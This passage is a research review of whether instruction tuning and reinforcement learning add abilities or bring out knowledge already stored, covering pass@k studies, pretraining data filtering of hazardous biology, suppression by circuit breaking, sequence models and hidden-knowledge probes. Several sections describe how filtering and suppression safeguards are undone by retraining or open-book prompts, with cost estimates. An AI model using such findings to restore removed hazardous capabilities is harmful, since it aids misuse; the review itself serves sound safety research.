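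Later experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how much of it is done. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training but answered correctly afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it was right 23.5% of the time. The paper concludes that short training mostly stabilizes the format of the answer, but sustained training also improves reasoning modestly.

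Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, questioned what a falling pass@256 means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 12.5%, and it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can lower the score on other problems by making the model's answers less varied. In their run, extending training from 5 passes to 20 raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model could learn to solve some new problems during such a run and still end with a lower pass@256.

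Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes are luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for their second experiment, in which training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight practice attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

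In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in Yue and colleagues' tests. The range of problems the model could solve grew early in training, in a phase Tang and colleagues call "discovery". In a longer second phase, "sharpening", the model refined its methods within that range. On this account, Yue and colleagues described sharpening correctly but missed discovery. However, Tang and colleagues also describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", so the base model may already have had a small probability of using those methods.

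Help from a stronger model can further widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving the model a teacher's guidance on a few problems slightly too hard for it, then training it with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. As with distillation, some of the new ability came from the teacher.

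Zhai and colleagues tested models on tasks with tools, where training might seem most likely to add ability. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, a model must first search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. If it may search only once, repeated attempts won't help. The study allowed up to five searches and 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions. After reinforcement learning, models could solve five questions they couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve one. After supervised tuning on the same training problems, they could solve three new questions but could no longer solve seven.

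The gain from reinforcement learning is too small to be convincing. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model could solve three new problems but could no longer solve three others, so a few changes in either direction are normal. The difference between the two kinds of training is more convincing, because nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised tuning. But the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the experiment measures what further training adds to a model that was already instruction-tuned.

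### Facts, formats and long tasks

These results suggest that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the task. Tuning is unlikely to add obscure facts that the training examples do not contain, and it can make existing facts harder to recall. A few examples in the prompt or better sampling can also produce the right format, so a gain that disappears when the base model is given a better prompt is not a new ability. Long tasks are harder to classify, because small improvements in reliability build up over many steps.

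If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task in about 0.5% of attempts, or one in 200. At 99% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time. By the strict definition, tuning that produced this improvement would add no ability, since both models can do every step and both will eventually complete the task given enough attempts. But the first model is nearly useless to someone who can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, while the second would give them a correct result more often than not.

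The difference almost vanishes if the user can check each step and ask again after a mistake. The less reliable model would then need about 56 attempts instead of 50, assuming its mistakes are random rather than ones it makes every time. For such a task, an expert may therefore gain little from instruction tuning, while a novice, who can't check the steps, could gain a great deal.

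## Experiments that remove knowledge before pretraining

When a tuned model answers a question that its base version got wrong, the base model may already have contained the fact, or the model may have learned it from the tuning examples. Researchers can separate these explanations by pretraining one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset with one subject removed, then testing what the second model can still do.

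### Why leaving text out gives causal evidence

Suppose two models learn from the same web text, except that the second never sees anything about making cheese. Both then get the same instruction tuning, on examples that don't mention cheese. If instruction tuning only makes existing knowledge accessible, only the first model should be able to explain what rennet does. If the tuning supplied the knowledge, both should be able to.

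The missing text is the only planned difference between the two models, so it is the likely cause of any large gap in their answers. Comparisons between models from different developers can't isolate a cause, because those models differ in size, data and training.

A model trained on filtered data may still have some of the removed knowledge, because the filter missed some documents or because the model inferred missing facts from related subjects. For example, a model that has learned how acid curdles milk and how enzymes cut proteins could guess a good deal about rennet. The experiment is also expensive, since each version of the data needs its own pretraining run.

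### A two-stage filter

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran this experiment on the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their base models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. None had a separate instruction-tuning stage, although the midtraining data included the instruction-style text described earlier.

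The filter had two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 specialist terms flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A chat model had extracted the terms from 15,231 research papers on the target subjects.
2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, judged whether each flagged document was really about those subjects. Some of its training examples were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that it would recognize the same knowledge in other forms.

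For cheese-making, the list might contain "rennet" and "curd". A restaurant review could use both words without explaining how to make cheese, so the second stage would ideally let it through.

The word list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues' "strong" filter removed all of them. Their "weak" filter also removed every flagged pretraining document, but it used the second stage in midtraining and removed 4.96% of the documents there. In a test that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The strong filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless biology.

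Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation, even with both stages applied to all the data. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, with a little text repeated to replace what was filtered out.

### What the filtered models could still answer

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. That model also beat chance on the robust and cloze subsets, so it had acquired measurable proxy knowledge before any chat training.

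The table gives percentage scores for the unfiltered model and four combinations of filters. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology subsets. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust subset | Cloze subset | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43 | 36 | 56 |
| Word list | Word list (strong) | 35 | 24 | 56 |
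| Word list | Both stages (weak) | 34 | 27 | 58 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35 | 26 | 57 |
| Both stages | Word list | 37 | 25 | 56 |

On the cloze subset, every filtered model scored within about two percentage points of chance, which is inside the margin of error for 1,076 questions. The strong filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%. On the full test, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9%, which is lower than the score from always choosing the longest answer.

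Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the average score from 56.1% to 55.5%, and the other filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one. Most of the weak filter's apparent gain came from one reading test, where the score rose seven points. The removed documents had little to do with that test, so small differences in the average probably mean little.

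The result is less clear on the robust subset, where filtered models scored 34% to 37%, nine to twelve points above chance. Knowledge of general biology may let a model rule out some options, and the filter may have missed some relevant text. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in the prompt, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model, especially on the cloze subset.

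Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the gap either. The extra practice that raised the unfiltered model's robust score by two points also raised the weakly filtered model's score by two points, from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at about ten points. If the filtered model had known the answers but not how to choose among options, practice should have helped it more.

A rise in a filtered model's score, however, is not proof that it has learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a chat model rewrite papers on the target subjects so that the facts were wrong, hoping that later training on them would lower the filtered models' scores further. The training often raised the scores instead. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar with the vocabulary and got better at guessing.

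### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A model can also fail a test because someone has trained it to suppress what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a model after pretraining so that its internal activity changes on text about the target subject but stays much the same on ordinary text. Filtering did slightly better on the cloze subset and circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice, so test scores alone did not show which models lacked the knowledge.

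O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered models and the suppressed model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The suppressed model's biology scores quickly recovered, but the filtered models' scores did not improve. The articles were not about the target subjects, so they are unlikely to have taught the suppressed model the answers. The knowledge must have stayed in its weights, and the extra training undid whatever was blocking it.

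This is some of the best evidence that later training can bring out knowledge a model already has. The suppressed model improved because it still had knowledge to recover, whereas the filtered models had almost none. This doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning works the same way, because suppression creates an artificial block that a normal base model doesn't have.

Training on the target subject itself, however, can teach a filtered model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of such training or fewer can usually undo suppression. Their filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the suppressed ones. That is still less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models originally.

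How much protection filtering gives depends on whether computing or data is harder to obtain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text was already available. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the training needed is not very large in absolute terms, but they expect collecting good text to be the main obstacle, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars and needing expert help. Nobody has measured how much worse the retraining works with poorly chosen text.

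A later comparison found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared these models with one that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge erased, using the method Li and colleagues published with WMDP. The document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as much medical text as the erased model to match an unfiltered one. Filtering individual tokens instead raised this to 13 times.

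The two studies used different subjects, suppression methods and model sizes, and Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicted medical text, not by its answers to questions. In both, filtering lasted longer than suppression, but the size of the advantage depends on the details of the experiment.

### Instruction tuning after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues did not put their filtered models through full instruction tuning, so they did not directly test whether it could restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford came closer to testing this by tuning their largest models after pretraining in two ways, one for multiple-choice questions and the other for chat.

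The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States, even after tuning on multiple-choice questions from several fields. Their scores on science and humanities subjects far from medicine did not noticeably fall. The tuning taught them how to answer such questions but did not give them the medical knowledge.

The result was similar after chat training. Rathi and Radford asked the chat models common health questions, and an AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were irrelevant or repetitive, and others were fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The chat-trained models responded like assistants, so a reader who judged only their tone might have missed how little they knew.

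This result fits the surfacing view of factual knowledge well, but the experiment tested small models on a very broad subject. A tuning set with thousands of detailed medical answers could presumably teach some medicine. The experiment also provides little evidence about skills such as planning or correcting mistakes, which tuning might improve without adding facts about the subject.

The filtered models could still recognize medical questions. In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions while answering others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A model with almost no knowledge of a subject can therefore learn to refuse questions about it, which is another reason not to treat a refusal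 as a sign of hidden knowledge.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to read intact. A user could give the cheese-free model a page from a dairy manual and ask why the milk isn't setting. If the page explains that boiling milk first can prevent rennet from working, the model can use that explanation to answer without having seen it in training.

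O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. They had a chat model write questions that an expert could answer unaided but a non-expert would find hard without the summary and easy with it. The models saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and were also given the summary in the "open-book" version.

With the summary in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as what it recalls. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different attacks. Combining them helped against some attacks, but no combination withstood further training on the subject together with an open-book prompt.

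In this report's terms, the filtered model does not store the information, but it can still help a user who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, since anyone able to find the document could read it themselves. That seems right for a single fact in a clear text, but less convincing for a novice with a dozen technical papers, who may need help to understand them and to see which parts fit together. The open-book test used one short summary per question, so it did not measure this kind of help.

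Search tools make the limitation more important because they let a model fetch documents itself. But a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could also benefit by giving only trusted users access to a library of specialist documents. It would lose that control once it published the weights, since users could then attach any documents they liked.

### Larger models and imperfect filters

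O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and they trained on too little text to match other open models of their size. A larger model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or infer more from related subjects. Experiments published in 2026 have tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but none used a model larger than O'Brien's.

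Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. With medical tokens removed, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Each further improvement in prediction takes much more computing than the last, so a moderate difference in prediction can correspond to an enormous difference in computing. The ratios therefore do not mean that the models had 7,000 or 30 times less knowledge.

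*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The scaling runs kept virology in the data and left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects as they got larger, while their performance on the remaining text stayed close to normal.

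Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on technical text mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text. Larger models have already learned most of that, so more of their improvement comes from learning facts specific to the subject. If this is right, filtering out technical text should reduce a large model's performance on it more than a small model's. But they ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes, did not study the effect of instruction tuning, and could not say whether the trend continues in the most capable models.

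Larger filtered models also seem harder to retrain, at least in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of text on the missing subjects, and the larger ones recovered less of the gap. This is partly because the same amount of text is a smaller share of a large model's training data. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less retraining than their smaller ones when it was measured as a share of the original training.

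Filtering works much less well when it misses many documents. Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, so the filter treated any target documents in that half as ordinary text. The filtered model then did as well on the target subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through training. A developer could remove half of the relevant documents and still produce a model with most of the ability.

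Models can learn even from short passages left in their training data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages, although its developers had selected English documents. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by removing the whole page, while a token filter can remove the phrase and keep the rest.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a more modest effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They pretrained models without text that a classifier had marked as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the chance baseline but preserved useful abilities. Much of the knowledge measured by this test therefore remained. For example, if chance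 were 25% and the unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

Filtering also seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact may appear in only a small share of documents, while a model can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without any rare information. They tested two small models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered one, and examples in the prompt led it into such behaviour more easily.

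### Biological sequence models

The main counter-evidence comes from models trained on DNA or protein sequences. They predict missing or upcoming letters, much as a language model predicts words, and scientists use them to estimate the effects of mutations. The developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

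*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this had worked. Its evaluation, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. The paper evaluated the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after further training on viral data.

Some of the excluded ability returned quickly. After less than an hour of training on related viruses, the model predicted the sequences of an unseen species about as well as harmless sequences from its original data. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus (a group of related species), long training improved predictions modestly in one case and not significantly in the other.

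They also found signs that Evo 2 had some ability from the start. Without retraining it, they used the measured effects of a few thousand mutations to fit a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the model's internal activity. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the true effects, similar to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Evo 2's ordinary output had reached only 0.03 on a closely related test.

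Much of that 0.16 may come from fitting the formula. Wei and colleagues tried the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, and it reached about two thirds of Evo 2's correlation. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes correlations of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. The tests also can't show how much ability the filter removed, because there was no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with.

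Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. As the models got larger, their correlation score for predicting mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, although the filtered models improved just as much on other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

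Sequence models may differ from text models because related organisms share much of their DNA. A model that learns one species has already learned most of a close relative's DNA, whereas knowing the capital of Australia does not help with the capital of Peru. This would explain why Wei and colleagues' model could fill in a missing species but struggled with a missing genus. Retraining data is also easier to find for sequence models, since public databases hold most of the relevant sequences, while experts may be needed to find and select useful text on a hazardous subject.

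Some predictions also depend on general rules that a model can learn from other data. In Maiwald and colleagues' two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral protein stability less than predictions of how well the virus would function. Protein stability follows much the same physics in every organism, so a model can learn a lot about it from non-viral data. Text models may show a similar difference. Leaving out documents can remove a specific fact that the remaining documents don't imply, but it is less likely to remove a conclusion that a capable model can work out from ordinary chemistry or biology.

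## Knowledge found inside the network but missing from its answers

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by the text it generated or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. When a model gets a question wrong, these tests can't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or present but unused. Some researchers have instead looked for the fact in the model's internal activity. Others have trained small models on invented facts, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

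### Reading an answer from a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true.

To train a probe, a researcher gives the model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and records the activations. Du and colleagues used one of the simplest methods. They averaged the activations for the true statements and subtracted the average for the false ones, which gave them a list of numbers, t. For a new statement with activations h, the probe calculates

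p(true) = σ(h · t)

Here h · t multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products, and σ converts the total into a probability. Du and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement, such as translations and chemical symbols, and tested them on a sixth. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were right 77% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind tested. Probes can therefore use a base model's activations to tell many true statements from false ones before any instruction tuning.

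The standard objection is that a probe may score well because of what it learned in its own training. A probe trained on thousands of questions about who makes which vehicle might learn that "BMW" is often the right answer, then do well on new questions without using any information the model holds about the vehicle. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and testing it on different facts. They can also try the same method on a model that can't have the knowledge. Wei and colleagues did this with a text model, which reached two thirds of Evo 2's result on viral mutations.

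A probe may also detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. Suppose a model has often read a composer's name near the word "Vienna" and wrongly says that the composer was born there. Its activations may look much like those for a true fact, because both answers come from strong associations in the training text. A probe is therefore more likely to detect a wild guess than a common misconception.

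### Facts a model can rank but not write

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much more knowledge a probe could find in a model than the model's output revealed. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. The roughly 1,700 questions were about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it.

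They defined knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to a question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

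One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and pairing each with the four incorrect answers makes eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
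| The same, corrected for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | Volvo Buses and BMW Group (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. Both were below 50%, so a yes-or-no classification would have rejected every candidate. A perfect K shows that the ranking is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has high confidence in the answer.

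The probe had a higher K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a 40% gap could mean that the probe put 70% of pairs in the right order and the best external method 50%. The best external method was always to ask the model whether a proposed answer was correct. Some knowledge that rarely appears in a model's answers is therefore available without a probe, if the user already has an answer to check.

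Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions to keep the probe from learning the answers itself. They used a linear classifier and trained it on 2,000 separate questions, removing overlaps such as a person who appeared in a training question and was also the answer to a test question. They chose training questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the probe had to distinguish between two answers to one question rather than detect whether the model knew the subject. The probe could still have learned some general patterns, and testing a control model that had never read the facts would give stronger evidence.

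For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. A preference for likely answers can't explain this ranking, because the model was very unlikely to write the correct answer. Even sampling far more heavily than in the lake-area trial would rarely elicit such facts.

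This knowledge is hard to use because a probe can rank answers but can't write them. The model's single most likely answer was correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples, but to add it, a user would need to know it already or have a list of all the possible answers. Someone with published weights could train a probe, but they would also need many questions with known answers.

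Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP can miss stored knowledge too, though their scores can also overstate it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes training one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. In two tuned models, the activations contained information about both, even when the model chose wrongly.

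Sometimes a better prompt may reveal knowledge that would otherwise take a probe to find. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge is facts the model can recall in the right context. Gekhman and colleagues did not test base models, so their results can't show how much instruction tuning adds.

### Invented biographies

*LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of this kind for rarely checking their conclusions against what the model saw in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and generated a six-sentence biography for each.

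They pretrained small models on these biographies alone. They tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had been trained on biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them.

With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. After tuning, it could answer the questions it had trained on, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people. A model with 682 million parameters, about five times as large, also failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

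More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to see how early in a biography the model's activations revealed each fact. With one biography per person, a probe placed soon after the name predicted the employer only about 2% of the time. Probes became accurate only just before the employer appeared in the text.

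The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", rather than "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out the details the model needs to answer it. When each person had five varied biographies, a probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly from the model's internal state soon after the name.

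Birth dates fit this explanation. They always came first in the single biographies, straight after the name, and the tuned model got 33% of them right, compared with an average of about 5% for the other five facts.

This limits the claim that instruction tuning brings out whatever a model has stored. The facts were in the weights, and the tuning taught the model how to answer questions, but the model still couldn't retrieve most of the facts from a person's name. A completion prompt could have retrieved them only if it included the part of the biography that came before them.

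The timing of the question training also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of training on them afterward, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. However, questions outnumbered biographies by four to one in that run, a much larger share than in ordinary pretraining. The question-and-answer text that developers now include in midtraining might have a similar but probably smaller effect.

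Adding varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people with only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to connect facts directly to names, and then done the same for everyone else.

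*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) gives another reason not to treat the first result as a general rule. Its models first memorized 100 facts of each kind in one fixed form. Training them on ordinary prompts for some of these facts then helped them retrieve the others, even with prompts they had not seen. The fixed form used a special token in place of a normal sentence, which may have tied each fact directly to its subject. Memorizing a single wording may therefore do less harm when no other text comes between the subject and the fact.

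### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning removes abilities a model already has. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count letters in strings of text, usually the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a".

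The model seems to have solved the new task by counting the "a"s and adding one. It did poorly on strings where this shortcut didn't work, and a probe could still read the number of "a"s from its activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its old ability to count "a"s. Jain and colleagues called this kind of small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

They found similar results with models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned six models in different ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data had no stories with twists.

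Two of the six models initially put twists in 12% of their stories, level with the control. After 30 steps of training, the proportion rose to 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. The control caught up after 3,000 steps, but it never predicted these stories as well as the two models did. Their faster start suggests that fine-tuning had left part of the ability in place, and the comparison with the control makes this stronger evidence than a probe alone would give.

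The wrapper account also fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that suppressed biology knowledge returned after training on unrelated articles. But Jain and colleagues used very small models and mostly studied tuning that narrowed or suppressed an ability. Their results show that tuning can hide an ability without deleting it, although faster training sometimes damaged the old skill in the counting experiments. The results provide little evidence about whether instruction tuning can add a new ability.

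### Activations before and after tuning

Later studies compared the base and tuned versions of full language models. Du and colleagues mapped where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a false statement, replaced the activations for one token in one layer with those from a matching true statement, and measured how far this moved the model's output from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every token and layer.

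The maps for the base and fully tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Part of this agreement comes from the method, which set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps. But activations from the base model worked almost every time Du and colleagues transferred them to the tuned model. Transfers in the other direction often failed, so tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. A truth probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned model as one trained on the tuned model itself, with differences of less than four percentage points.

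These tests used simple true-or-false statements, so they don't show how easily either version can produce a fact. Two models could store the area of a lake in the same place, yet when asked for it, one might state it in most of its answers and the other almost never.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured where instruction tuning changes a network most by comparing base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They scored the similarity between the two versions, with 1 meaning the same overall structure. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. Swapping a fifth of the layers between the base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

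The layers that change most during tuning are not always the most useful ones to train. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained only one block of middle layers in the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.5% on school mathematics, compared with 28% when they used a standard method on all layers. In the smallest model, training only the last layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Tuning can therefore improve performance through changes deep inside the network, even if the largest changes are near the output.

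The effect of tuning can also differ widely between model families. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on explaining things by analogy. For each model, Xu took the average activations on requests for an analogy, subtracted the average on requests for a literal explanation, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a neutral request. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for use of analogy, fluency and relevance, and Xu combined the three scores with a harmonic mean.

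| Model family | Base models | Tuned models | Gap within each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (three pairs) | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 | 1.99–2.54 |
| Llama-3.1 (one pair) | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5 (three pairs) | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 | 0.09–0.66 |

Xu attributes these differences to how much instruction data each base model had seen in pretraining, which Xu lists as none for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and a substantial amount for Qwen-2.5. That fits the Qwen results, but Llama's gap is less than half as large as any of Gemma's. Either instruction data is not the whole explanation, or Llama had seen more of it than Xu assumed.

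The Gemma base models' overall scores are also low partly because they failed to answer the request, scoring only about 1.2 out of 5 for relevance. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives a lot of weight to one low score, so an answer with 3 for analogy, 3 for fluency and 1.2 for relevance would get only 2.0. Xu also describes the effect on these models inconsistently, reporting measurements in which the added activations barely changed their output but writing in the discussion that they changed it a lot. The experiment is better evidence that base models differ from each other than that tuning gave Gemma a new ability, and it did not test facts.

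### Why the number of sources matters for technical knowledge

Some technical facts appear in far more texts than others. Textbooks, lecture notes, exam questions and forum posts all explain how to tune a piano, each in its own words and order. The string tension for a rare piano from the 1890s might appear in only one repair manual. A model could memorize all of these texts and still answer questions only about ordinary tuning. Extra copies of the manual might not help much, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models still couldn't answer questions about biographies they had been trained on hundreds of times.

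Larger models show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encoded rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also reports, from controlled pretraining experiments, that too little variety in the contexts where facts appear can make it harder for a model to generalize.

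A fact with only one source may still be accessible if the model has read varied accounts of similar facts. If most pianos had several manuals each, a model might learn to connect string tensions directly to the names of pianos, and do the same for a piano with only one manual. By the same reasoning, obscure details may be easier to get from a model when the field is well documented. Nobody appears to have tested this on hazardous knowledge, where secrecy might also reduce the number and variety of sources.

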